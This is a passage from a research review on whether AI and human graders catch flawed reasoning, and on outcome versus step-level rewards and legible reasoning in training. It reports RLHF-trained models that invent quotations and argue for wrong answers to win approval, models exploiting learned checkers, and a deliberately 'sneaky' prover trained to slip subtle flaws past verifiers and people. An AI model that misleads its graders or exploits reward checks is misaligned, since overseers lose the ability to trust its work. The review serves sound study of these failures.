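The researchers trained probes on the internal activations of four open-weight models to distinguish sound solutions from flawed ones, using only solutions that each model had graded correctly. The probe for GPT-oss-20B was right about 89% of the time on new solutions that the model had graded correctly, but less than half the time on flawed solutions that the model had judged sound. As the model wrote its evaluations of those flawed solutions, the probe's estimated probability that the reasoning was valid rose from about 0.5 to over 0.8.

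This is weaker evidence than it seems. The model's verdicts were all correct in the probe's training examples, so the probe may have learned to predict the verdict rather than validity. If so, it would fail whenever the verdict was wrong. Another result suggests that the model sometimes detects a flaw but still judges the solution valid. When the researchers trained a probe on all the solutions, including flawed ones the model had accepted, it classified 84.0% of the shuffled solutions as flawed, whereas GPT-oss-20B itself judged only 22.8% of them to be flawed.

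The last experiment changed a model's internal representation of the answer. The researchers took flawed solutions that the model had accepted and made copies with the answer raised by 1. They recorded the model's activity at the wrong answer in each copy, then substituted it while the model processed the original solution. This reversed 52% to 86% of verdicts, depending on the model. The answer therefore influences the verdict, but a good grader should also reject a solution that seems to have the wrong answer. In one algebra problem, GPT-oss-20B rejected the solution after the swap because a coefficient was 22 instead of 21, so it may still have missed the solution's circular argument.

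In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) ran a test that better separates the answer from the steps. They changed numbers in 720 correct solutions to mathematics problems and asked three AI judges whether the reasoning was acceptable.

| Version of the solution | Accepted by V4-Flash | Accepted by Qwen3.6 | Accepted by R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 93% | 98% | 90% |
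| One number changed in the middle | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Only the final answer changed | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Answer changed everywhere it appears | 25% | 54% | 62% |

V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 accepted solutions more often when the answer was changed everywhere than when it was changed only at the end, even though changing it everywhere damages the reasoning more. They seem to have mainly checked whether each solution agreed with its own answer. Changing a number in the middle made no clear difference to any of the judges. This result is less certain, because a judge could treat one wrong digit as a slip, and the researchers didn't check whether later steps used each altered number.

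These judges matter because CoT-Pass@k, a published measure of reasoning, relies on one. Pass@k is the share of questions that a model answers correctly at least once in k attempts, and CoT-Pass@k counts a correct attempt only if the judge also approves the reasoning. With 64 attempts, the two scores differed by an average of 19.7 percentage points for an older generation of models but only 4.1 for newer ones. The newer models may reason better, but the smaller gap isn't good evidence of that if the judge overlooks wrong steps.

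AI judges can detect some flaws in reasoning. *C2-Faith* (2026) inserted steps that did not follow from the rest of the reasoning, and all three judges noticed 79.8% of them, though they often located the problem only approximately.

### Models trained to check steps

A *process reward model* is trained to score each step of a solution, so one might expect it to do better. Sun and colleagues tested three of them and a general judging model called Jev. Two of the process reward models gave each step a probability of being correct, and the researchers counted a solution as rejected if any step scored below 0.5.

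Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B did best of the four graders on VAIR, catching 93.8% of the flawed solutions with wrong answers but only 67.8% of those with right answers. The worst caught 41.6%. All four caught most circular arguments but only 18% to 49% of missing steps. When the Qwen model missed a flawed solution, the lowest score it gave any step averaged above 0.8, about the same as for a sound solution.

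Sun and colleagues suggest two causes but tested neither. One is that the models may judge each step too much in isolation. For example, in Ana's problem, "20 − 12 = 8" is true even if the solution never explained where the 12 came from.

The other possible cause is how developers label steps for training. To avoid paying people, they often have a language model continue the solution several times from each step, and score the step by how often the continuations reach the right answer. If a solution to Ana's problem skips the multiplication, a capable model will fill it in and still reach 8, so the incomplete solution gets a high score. Models that are better at solving problems fill in more of these gaps, which makes the scores less useful for detecting them.

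*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that the training data can also contain far more correct steps than incorrect ones, because even a failed solution usually has many correct steps before its first mistake. A model trained on such data tends to overrate steps that merely sound plausible.

### Are people better judges?

Sun and colleagues found a much smaller gap in people, who were 6.3 percentage points worse at judging VAIR solutions than at solving problems. They link this to the theory that people evolved to be wary of misleading arguments. But the comparison favours people in one respect, because they saw only primary-school word problems, while the models also graded competition problems and did worse on those.

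People also marked down more of the sound solutions, 16.9% compared with at most 9.5% for any model. A grader that marks down more solutions will catch more flawed ones by chance. One way to allow for this is to average accuracy on VAIR with accuracy on sound solutions, which gives people 78.8%, GPT-5 at most 74%, and Claude Fable 5 about 87% or more. By this measure, the best model judged reasoning better than these participants did, even though its set included harder problems.

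People were close to chance at judging solutions with missing steps, but it isn't obvious that they were wrong. In one problem, Henry makes a 60-mile bicycle trip and stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The flawed solution works out that 40 miles remain after the first stop, then states that he rode 25 miles between the stops without showing that 40 − 15 = 25. DeepSeek-R1 gave it full marks because the subtraction was implied. Sun and colleagues count this as a rationalization, but the solution is arguably valid, since the 15 miles are in the question and any competent reader can do the subtraction.

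The grading instructions mentioned logical leaps as a fault, but none of the six worked examples showed a missing step. Shuffled solutions are also debatable, since every statement in them may be true and a reader can put them in order. The examples made clear that shuffled steps should lose marks, so a model that gave them a 3 failed to follow instructions, which is different from failing to recognise a false argument. VAIR therefore probably overstates how often models accept reasoning that competent people would reject. Missing premises are a more serious flaw, because the solution uses a fact that nobody supplied. The three open-weight models with published figures caught only 63% to 73% of them.

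*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern outside mathematics. In the study, 800 people saw AI explanations of moral judgments about pictured situations and said whether the reasoning contained an error. They reported an error in 69.0% of explanations with a planted contradiction and 66.3% of those with invented details, but only 39.4% of those with an omission. They also reported errors in 15.5% of the explanations that had none.

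People who agreed with the model's verdict were somewhat less likely to report an error, which looks like a human form of answer confirmation bias, though the study doesn't show which caused which. Confident wording also made people less likely to notice errors. The supposed author can also matter. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people rated comments containing a fallacy 1.47 points lower than sound comments when there was no label, but only 0.42 points lower when the comments were labeled as written by a person.

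### Persuasive wrong answers

The researchers planted the flaws in these experiments, but a model trained to win approval might produce more convincing flaws of its own. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) examined reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for responses that score highly with a second model trained on human ratings. They hired 35 people to judge answers about long stories, with three minutes for each, and 10 programming students to judge code, with ten minutes for each.

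After RLHF, people approved more of the models' work, although it was barely more accurate. People accepted 70.2% of wrong answers in one version of the story task, up from 46.7%, and 47.9% in programming, up from 29.6%. The trained models invented quotations and statistics, argued more consistently for wrong answers, and wrote code that was harder to read but passed the simple tests people tried.

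In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems with the training. The original code had cut the stories so short that in roughly 87% of cases the model didn't have enough information to answer. The reward model did not receive the story, so it could reward only how convincing an argument sounded. When Chandna and colleagues used full stories and a newer model in one version of the task, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and they found no sign that the model was learning to persuade instead of answering correctly.

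The study with people wasn't repeated, so its finding that people accepted more wrong answers from the original models still stands. It is poor evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect, because few developers would train a model on questions it can't answer. But it shows what can happen when a reward depends on a grader who can't check the facts.

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) found some support for the original concern. After one model learned from preferences between pairs of responses, AI raters became worse at spotting its wrong answers from its explanations. The most accurate of the seven models compared also tended to write explanations that were less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. In a small test, explanations didn't help people either. The 19 students judged 83.6% of answers correctly when they saw only the answer, and 80.9%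 when they also saw the reasoning.

Those students could often solve the problems themselves, but Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, chose people who mostly couldn't. They gave secondary-school graduates questions from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam, along with answers from DeepSeek-R1, half of which were wrong. They split participants into five groups of 25 and showed each group a different kind of explanation.

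| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw a trace accepted many more right answers than people who saw nothing, and no more wrong ones. That result is more favorable to traces than the paper's conclusion that they persuade people whether or not the answer is right. But people who saw a trace still accepted more than half of the wrong answers, so it rarely helped them catch a mistake. Arguments for and against the answer helped most with catching mistakes, but each percentage comes from only about 100 judgments, so a difference of seven points could be chance.

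Hearing both sides isn't a reliable safeguard either. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), people judged disputes in which some arguments exploited known biases. Their accuracy sometimes varied with what they relied on, such as physical evidence, but nothing they relied on protected them from those arguments.

### Measures that remain usable

Formal checkers don't have these biases, because their results don't depend on how convincing a step sounds. But someone has to define in advance what counts as an error. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) shows this limit in records of AI agents carrying out clinical tasks, which contained faults planted by the researchers. A rule-based checker caught 71% of the faults, including every action on the wrong patient but none of the wrong medical codes. A majority vote of AI judges caught 87%, including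 all the wrong codes, and the two methods together caught 97%. The benchmark's usual grader approved all 38 runs in which the agent had skipped a required laboratory check.

For reasoning that nobody can formalise, expert panels are the best available standard, and AI judges need checking against them. In *LemmaBench* (2026), mathematicians reviewed 44 research-level proofs that an AI judge had accepted. They confirmed between 67% and 83% of the proofs, depending on which model wrote them. When the judge assessed each step separately, it was instead too strict, rejecting proofs for imprecision that a mathematician would ignore.

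The solution hacking audit relied on one expert, which is not enough. In *BenGER* (2026), a study of German legal reasoning, reviewers' marks for the same solution were 23.9 points apart on average, but their pooled marks were fairly reliable, at 0.84 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A panel also needs a suitable marking scale. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) compared AI judges with a human grader on 1,000 proofs and found 45 that the judges passed and the human failed. The human gave 32 of these a 4 or 5 out of 7, but the judges could only give 0, 1, 6 or 7, so they could not record that a proof was mostly correct but had a gap.

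Planted flaws show how far to trust any grader, human or AI. Taşaltı and colleagues propose that anyone who publishes a score for reasoning should also report how the judge responds to solutions with damaged steps and right answers. The results can then be used to correct the score:

true share of flawed solutions = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false alarm rate)

Suppose a grader catches 52% of planted flaws and wrongly flags 5% of sound solutions. If it flags 15% of a model's right answers, the true share with flawed reasoning is about (15% − 5%) ÷ (52% − 5%), or 21%. The judges that accepted solutions with a changed number as often as unedited ones have a catch rate equal to their false alarm rate. Their verdicts contain no information about that kind of flaw, and the formula divides by zero.

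The correction works only if the planted flaws resemble the ones models make on their own. Park and colleagues examined explanations that six models had written without interference and found that the most common error was omission. Omissions are also the hardest errors for both people and models to catch, so a grader tested mainly on planted contradictions would look more reliable than it is.

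## Does rewarding correct answers make reasoning valid, or must the steps be rewarded?

Graders miss many flaws in reasoning steps, so a developer who rewards the steps may reward flawed ones. Checking a final answer is much more reliable, and developers would not need to grade the steps if rewarding correct answers also made the reasoning valid.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that rewarding correct answers should reinforce valid reasoning on average, because valid reasoning reaches the correct answer more often than invalid reasoning. This should hold even though the reward doesn't depend on the steps.

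### When the argument works

Their proof concerns a simplified version of GRPO, in which a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. Let p be the share of attempts with valid reasoning, α the chance that a valid attempt gives the right answer, and β the same chance for an invalid attempt. The mean reward is

μ = pα + (1 − p)β

and its standard deviation is σ = √(μ(1 − μ)). In a large group of attempts, the average advantages are

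valid attempts: (α − μ) ÷ σ = (1 − p)(α − β) ÷ σ

invalid attempts: (β − μ) ÷ σ = −p(α − β) ÷ σ

If α is greater than β, a condition Wen and colleagues call logical coherence, the first is positive and the second negative, so training makes valid reasoning more likely. The proof also assumes that the group is large enough for a stable mean and includes both right and wrong answers.

Suppose 30% of attempts are valid and 90% of those give the right answer. The table compares invalid attempts that are usually wrong with invalid attempts that use a good shortcut.

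| | Invalid attempts right 20% of the time | Invalid attempts right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | 0.41 | 0.935 |
| Standard deviation | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Average advantage, valid | +1.00 | −0.14 |
| Average advantage, invalid | −0.43 | +0.06 |

With the shortcut, the signs reverse and training favours invalid reasoning. The argument fails whenever relying on a spurious feature gives the right answer more often than valid reasoning does. This can easily happen on long problems, where a step-by-step derivation has many more chances to go wrong than a shortcut does. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that spurious correlations can break their first assumption, and suggest human feedback or outside examples as remedies.

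A shortcut can also spread while the assumption still holds. Suppose 10% of all attempts use an invalid shortcut that is right 95% of the time, and another 60% are invalid in other ways and right 7.5% of the time. Together, the invalid attempts are right 20% of the time, so the first column of the table applies. But the shortcut's average advantage is about 1.10, higher than the 1.00 for valid reasoning. If attempts become more common in proportion to their advantage, the shortcut grows fastest. As the failing attempts disappear, β rises towards 0.95 and the assumption breaks. Wen and colleagues expect β to fall during training, but their theorem doesn't prove that it will.

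Multiple-choice questions raise β even without a shortcut in the data, because a blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) recommends adding more wrong options and making them harder to rule out, so that flawed reasoning is less likely to produce the correct answer.

### Counting only answers with valid reasoning

Wen and colleagues were responding to a 2025 study by Yue and colleagues, which found that a base model, given enough attempts, could solve as many problems as the same model after reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training only made models find solutions they could already produce. Wen and colleagues suspected that many of the base model's successes were luck, and created CoT-Pass@K to exclude them. If a model makes G attempts at a question and D of them have both a right answer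 and valid reasoning, the chance that K attempts drawn from the G include at least one of these is

CoT-Pass@K = 1 − C(G − D, K) ÷ C(G, K)

where C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K things from n. Ordinary Pass@K uses the number of right answers in place of D. If 5 of 10 attempts have the right answer but only one has valid reasoning, Pass@5 is 99.6% and CoT-Pass@5 is 50%.

One of their examples shows how errors can cancel out to give a right answer. Each corner of an octagon is coloured red or blue at random, and the problem asks how likely it is that some rotation moves every blue corner to a position that was originally red. The base model, Qwen2.5-32B, counted 20, 40 and 46 suitable colourings with two, three and four blue corners. The correct counts are 28, 56 and 22. Both sets add up to 106, so the final answer was right. The model may have remembered the answer to this 2024 competition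 problem and adjusted its counts to fit, but we can't tell from the solution alone.

The researchers compared the base model with a version that others had trained with outcome rewards. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, the trained version scored clearly higher on CoT-Pass@K for every K up to 1,024. The 2025 result is more convincing because those problems came out after the base model's training data ended. On two easier sets, MATH-500 and AMC23, training made little difference, since the base model solved most problems validly within a few attempts. Training brought no improvement on Minerva, which includes many physics problems. The training problems were all mathematical, with whole-number answers.

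These scores depend on an AI judge with 8 billion parameters. It checked each trace three times, and the researchers reported results for traces that passed at least once, by majority, and every time. A judge that accepted a flawed trace 40% of the time would accept it on all three checks only about 6% of the time if its errors were independent. But a judge that misses a certain kind of flaw will probably miss it on every check. Taşaltı and colleagues found judges that accepted solutions with an altered number as often as unedited ones. Wen and colleagues confirmed some of the hardest cases by hand, so the flaws they found in the base model's solutions are real. The validity of the trained model's approved solutions is less certain, because the judge may have accepted them for their style.

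Wen and colleagues also repeated the training themselves. The share of correct answers with approved reasoning rose from the first training steps, on both easy and hard problems. After 180 steps, the model answered nearly all the easy training questions correctly, but many of those solutions still contained flaws. Outcome rewards can do little to fix these flaws, because GRPO gets no training signal from a group of attempts that are all correct.

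### Why the mazes came out differently

In the maze experiments, outcome rewards left the Searchformer model with fewer valid traces. The first assumption doesn't explain this, because a trace that passes the maze checker always ends in a legal path, so α was effectively 1. The published figures imply that on Searchformer mazes, reinforcement learning raised β, the success rate of invalid traces, from about 20% to 82%.

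The likely explanation is that the theorem assumes training can adjust the probabilities of valid and invalid attempts independently. In a real network, all attempts use the same weights, so reinforcing a successful trace that contains an illegal step may make that step more common in all attempts, including those that would otherwise have been valid. The maze experiments did not test this explanation.

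The model trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace, so p was zero and training had no valid reasoning to reinforce. Wen and colleagues started from a model that already wrote some valid mathematics, and they used a more lenient judge than the maze checker. Their theorem and the maze results are compatible because the theorem describes how much a single update reinforces or discourages each kind of attempt on average, which doesn't determine the outcome of training.

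The argument also fails if the answer doesn't depend on the trace. Valid and invalid traces then precede right answers about equally often, so α and β are nearly equal and both advantages are close to zero. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, found signs of this when they trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 40 kinds of puzzle. They used two measures:

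- *Causal importance* compares the model's confidence in its answer after the whole trace with its confidence when the trace is cut short. It is zero if the trace makes no difference.
- *Sufficiency* is how often another model, GPT-4o-mini, gives the same answer from the trace alone as from the trace and the question together. The researchers first delete the answer from the trace.

After training with outcome rewards, causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency on 17. Both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. Where both measures ended below 0.15, a model trained to answer immediately did as well or slightly better. On one task, rearranging a grid of numbers, accuracy improved while the traces shrank to vague plans. A trace too vague to lead another model to an answer can't be a valid derivation of it, though neither measure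 tests validity directly.

Yu and colleagues tried two remedies. On eight tasks where sufficiency and causal importance were both near zero, they first trained the model to imitate traces from a stronger model, o3-mini, with the final answers removed. After 64 of these examples and then reinforcement learning, sufficiency reached about 0.65, compared with less than 0.1 without the examples, and causal importance reached about 0.4, compared with 0.05. The second remedy was to add one of the two measures to the reward, which improved the traces without any examples and kept accuracy about the same. A model could inflate its sufficiency score by copying the question into its trace, but the gains remained when the researchers removed these copies before scoring.

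### The first process rewards

Before reasoning models existed, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared rewarding correct answers with rewarding correct steps in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on school-level problems and had people check the steps of solutions with right answers. In one such solution, the model multiplied 6 face masks a day by 2 to get the number used in two days, but wrote that there are "2 days in a day".

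| Training | Wrong answers | Right answers with a reasoning error |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement of right answers | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement of right answers | 20.2% | 12.1% |
| Imitation, then a reward model trained on answers | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then a reward model trained on steps | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Reinforcing right answers gave similar answer accuracy to imitating good solutions, but left more reasoning errors. The difference is uncertain, because raters often disagreed about what counted as an error. Counting only errors that both raters found, the rates were 7.9% for reinforcement and 4.8% for imitation. Neither method rewarded individual steps, so this comparison doesn't show what doing so would achieve.

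In the last two rows, a second model scored the solutions during training and also chose the best of 96 at the end. Surprisingly, a scoring model trained only on final answers reduced reasoning errors as much as one trained on human judgments of each step. The answer-trained model's scores for individual steps agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the answer-based labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suggest that it was easier for the model to recognise a correct step than to work out the answer. They also warn that the result may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers (a low β, in Wen and colleagues' terms). Where shortcuts work well, a scoring model trained on answers would probably learn to approve them.

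*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used harder problems and far more labels. People marked 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as correct, incorrect or unclear. A reward model learned to predict these labels and scored each solution by multiplying the probabilities that its steps were correct. Across 500 competition problems, each with many solutions, the highest-scoring solution had the right answer 78.2% of the time. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it had the right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on answers and 61.3% for a majority vote.

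Lightman and colleagues used the reward model only to select among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them, and they scored the selected solutions by their answers. In a smaller experiment that is more informative about reasoning, they labeled the same solutions in three ways and trained a reward model on each set of labels. Step labels worked best. Labels for whole solutions worked better when a strong step checker supplied them than when they came from checking the answer. The researchers attribute this difference to answer checking, which marks a solution as good even if it reaches the right answer by wrong reasoning.

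### Rewarding steps during reinforcement learning

Researchers have since used process rewards in training. *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026), by Zhang, Mao and colleagues, offers the most informative comparison because a logic program checks the steps. The model must state each step's premises, conclusion and rule, and the program checks whether the premises could be true and the conclusion false. Suppose every manager has access to a building and Alex is not a manager. The conclusion that Alex has no access fails this check, because Alex could have access for another reason.

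A malformed step earns a reward of 0, a well-formed step that doesn't follow earns 0.1, and a step that follows but misuses its rule or makes no progress earns 0.3. A step that passes every check earns 1. The model also gets credit for a right answer, but only on the steps that lead to it. The researchers removed each part of the reward in turn and tested Qwen3-8B on hard logic problems.

| Training | Right answers | Steps that follow | Steps that also use their rule correctly |
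|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 92.6% | 93.6% | 90.2% |
| Without step checks | 90.3% | 82.5% | 57.7% |
| With answer credit for every step | 89.6% | 93.6% | 85.7% |

Without the step checks, accuracy fell by only 2.4 points, but the share of steps that passed every logical check fell by 32.5 points, so accuracy barely reflected the change in reasoning. The test somewhat favours the full method because it applies the same kind of check as the training. But the improvement carried over to FOLIO, a set of problems that needed rules absent from training. The share of steps in which the model used its rules correctly rose from 38.9% before training to 59.7% after. However, the method requires every premise in formal logic, which few real problems provide.

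A cruder process reward can make reasoning worse. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a model with only half a billion parameters on school-level problems. They rewarded it for the share of steps in its solution whose results matched a reference solution.

| Reward | Right answers | Valid traces |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.1% | 56% |
| Answers only | 53.8% | 40% |
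| Steps only | 63.7% | 22% |
| 90% steps, 10% answers | 61.1% | 60% |

Rewarding steps gave the best accuracy but the fewest valid traces, although the paper's abstract reports higher validity. The traces were much too long, and an AI judge often found contradictions in them. This happened because the reward checks the number each step produces but not how the step reached it, which makes it a series of small outcome rewards. Mixing in a small share of answer reward seems to have fixed the problem, but each result comes from one training run, and the validity figures cover only 45 problems.

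### Models that check their own proofs

A logic program can't check an ordinary written proof, and a proof often has no final answer to compare with a known one. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to check proofs. Mathematicians scored proofs as 1 for complete, 0.5 for sound with minor errors, and 0 for fatally flawed. The model received a higher reward the closer its score was to theirs.

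This reward also had a loophole, because a checker could give a bad proof the right score through invalid reasoning, by citing faults that weren't there. The researchers trained a second checker to judge whether the reported faults were real and justified the score. When they added its judgments to the reward, the average quality of the first checker's reports, as measured by the second checker, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores.

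They then trained a model to write a proof and assess it. The reward was

0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × accuracy of the self-assessed score × quality of the self-assessment

A model gets no reward for a fatally flawed proof that it calls complete, but up to 0.24 if it reports the flaw. For a proof with minor errors, it gets at most 0.62 if it admits them and at most 0.50 if it claims the proof is complete. A complete proof with an accurate assessment gets 1. The reward therefore encourages the model to find its mistakes and, above all, to correct them before it submits the proof.

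Human experts graded the results. The system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. It used a lot of computation, with 64 candidate proofs per problem, 64 checks of each and up to 16 rounds of revision. The results are direct evidence of human-valid reasoning, because they show that a model trained with an AI grader can write proofs that people accept. How much the proof reward contributed is unknown, because Shao and colleagues did not train the same model on answers alone for comparison.

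### Objections to process rewards

The first objection to rewarding steps was that labelling them is expensive, because the labellers must understand them. Lightman and colleagues reduced the expense by labelling mainly wrong-answer solutions that their current checker rated highly, which they estimate made each label about 2.6 times as useful. But this leaves few examples of flawed reasoning with a right answer, which may be one reason why step checkers miss such flaws. Shao and colleagues replaced human labels entirely in their last two rounds. Their system checked each new proof many times and tested any reported faults with the second checker. It counted a proof with no confirmed faults as correct, and discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In spot checks, its labels agreed well with expert opinion, though any faults the checker missed every time would pass into the next round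 of training.

A more serious objection is that a model can learn to exploit the checker. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that learned step checkers bring back this weakness, which answer checking had removed, and proposes programmed checks on each operation instead. These are harder to fool, but checking that an operation returns the right type of data doesn't show that it was the right operation to use.

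Repeated checking also helps. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) accepts a proof only if all eight runs of its checker accept it. If each run had an independent 30% chance of detecting a flaw, eight runs would catch it 94% of the time. But if each run also had a 5% chance of rejecting a sound proof, about a third of sound proofs would fail.

Other researchers keep the answer check and limit the step checker's influence. *VeriGate* (2026) does this because answer checks are reliable but don't assess individual steps, while learned step checkers are informative but can be exploited. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses fluent attempts that reach a wrong answer. It takes each wrong attempt's step score and subtracts the average for all wrong attempts. Two wrong attempts with step scores of 0.8 and 0.4 then get bonuses of +0.2 and −0.2, so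 wrong attempts as a group gain nothing. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) ranks the attempts with right answers by the quality of their reasoning and gives the better ones more of the reward. Outcome rewards alone would treat these attempts alike, but the ranking still relies on an AI judge.

Finally, process rewards may penalise valid methods that the developer didn't expect, as Palandye and colleagues' reward does. If the reference solution to Ana's problem is "3 × 4 = 12, 20 − 12 = 8", a model that subtracts 4 euros three times gets 16, then 12, then 8. Its reasoning is valid, but it loses credit for the 16 because that number isn't in the reference solution.

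A checker can avoid this by testing whether each step follows. Shao and colleagues' checker works without reference solutions, so an unfamiliar proof can still get full marks. But formal checks can be too strict. In Zhang and colleagues' system, a step that follows from its premises but combines two rules may score only 0.3, even if any competent reader would accept it.

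## How can reasoning be made sound and understandable to people?

A logic program can confirm that every step of an argument follows, but the argument may still be too long or tangled for a person to read. Training a model to take sound steps therefore doesn't ensure that people can follow them. The two aims can even conflict, because the text that teaches a model most isn't always the easiest for people to understand.

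### Traces that help models and traces that help readers

In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) trained models on four kinds of reasoning trace, then had people read the traces. The questions came from CoTemp QA, a dataset about events that overlap in time. For example, a question might list the dates of someone's jobs and homes, then ask where the person worked while living in Paris.

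The first kind of trace came from DeepSeek-R1, on questions it had answered correctly. GPT-4o-mini turned these traces into the second kind, summaries of under 100 words, and the third, explanations of why the answer was right. A program produced the fourth kind by picking out the relevant facts, so these traces were correct by construction.

The researchers fine-tuned two Llama and two Qwen models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on 3,798 questions and tested them on another 950. R1's traces produced the highest accuracy in every model except the larger Qwen. The program's correct traces and a set of deliberately incorrect ones helped least.

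They then recruited 100 people, 25 for each kind of trace. Participants all saw the same five questions and answers, with one kind of trace per person, and rated statements about the traces from 1 to 5. At the end, they also rated how demanding and frustrating the task had been.

| Rating, from 1 to 5 | R1 traces | Summaries | Explanations | Program's traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I could follow each step" | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
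| No major gaps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| Consistent with the facts given | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |
| Mental demand | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Frustration | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

The paper calls these figures medians, but a median of 25 whole-number ratings would be a whole number, so they are presumably averages. It also groups the statements about gaps and consistency under "faithfulness", but readers can't judge faithfulness in the sense used here, because the text doesn't show what caused the answer.

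Even so, three of the models learned most from R1's traces, which people found hardest to follow, and least from the clearest traces. R1's traces may have helped for reasons other than being hard to read, since they also differed from the program's traces in length, style and author. A trace that only points to the right fact may also give a model little to learn from.

The result may not extend far beyond this kind of question. Bhambri and colleagues did not test mathematics, programming or models above 8 billion parameters. In the same research group's maze experiments, a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters did best on most types of maze after training on correct traces. A trace can teach the definite procedure used to search a maze, whereas finding one fact in a short list hardly needs a procedure.

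Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should use traces only to improve models and should produce separate explanations for people. Their ratings support this on clarity, since summaries scored more than a point higher than the original traces. But a text that seems clear may not help people judge the answer. In Palod and colleagues' study of exam questions, people who saw summaries were, if anything, slightly worse at telling right answers from wrong ones than people who saw full traces.

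### Writing for a weaker checker

In an earlier OpenAI project, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured legibility by how well a reader could tell right solutions from wrong ones. They trained a strong model, the *prover*, to write solutions that a much weaker model, the *verifier*, could check. They hoped people would also find such solutions easier to check. Both models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and in the main experiments the verifier was pretrained with about a thousandth of the prover's compute.

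The goal is a prover-verifier pair with two properties. *Completeness* means that the prover's solutions are right and the verifier accepts them. *Soundness* means that no model of the prover's kind can get a wrong solution past the verifier, even if it tries. Kirchner and colleagues prove that, in an idealised game where the verifier commits to its strategy first, finding an equilibrium amounts to finding such a pair. In the proof, the prover can be any function, so the result doesn't guarantee that training real networks will reach an equilibrium.

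The training used school-level word problems with known answers and ran in rounds. At the start of each round, the researchers trained a new verifier to score right solutions above wrong ones, using equal numbers of each from the starting model and the provers of earlier rounds. They then trained a new prover against that verifier, prompting it to be either "helpful", by writing convincing solutions with right answers, or "sneaky", by writing convincing solutions with wrong ones. The next verifier learned from the sneaky solutions, so the old tricks worked less well on it.

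The reward depended on how a solution's score compared with the average for the same problem and role. Here is the reward a prover received for a solution that scored 1.5 above the average, and for one that scored below it.

| Verifier's score | Role | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 above average | helpful | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| 1.5 above average | sneaky | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Below average | either | −1 | −1 |

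For comparison, the researchers trained another prover only for correct answers. It became very accurate, but it began solving each problem in several ways, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible while still reaching the right answer. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate as this training went on.

With each round of prover-verifier training, people checked the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, the solutions were as legible as those of the starting model, which had learned from mathematics written by people, and far more of them were correct. But the helpful prover never became as accurate as the model trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a *legibility tax*. They suspect they overestimated it, because they used the same text to solve the problem and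 to explain the solution.

The sneaky prover also improved. Its early solutions contained obvious blunders, while later ones might have a single flaw, such as a sentence translated into the wrong equation. People caught fewer of these flaws as the rounds went on, although this finding comes from a pilot study with design problems. The method produces a model that is good at misleading people as well as one whose solutions are easy to check.

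The verifier also had to be the right size. When it had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computation, training was unstable and the prover ended up both weak and hard to follow. When it was as large as the prover, it did not become harder to fool, and the prover became accurate but hard to follow. The researchers suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself.

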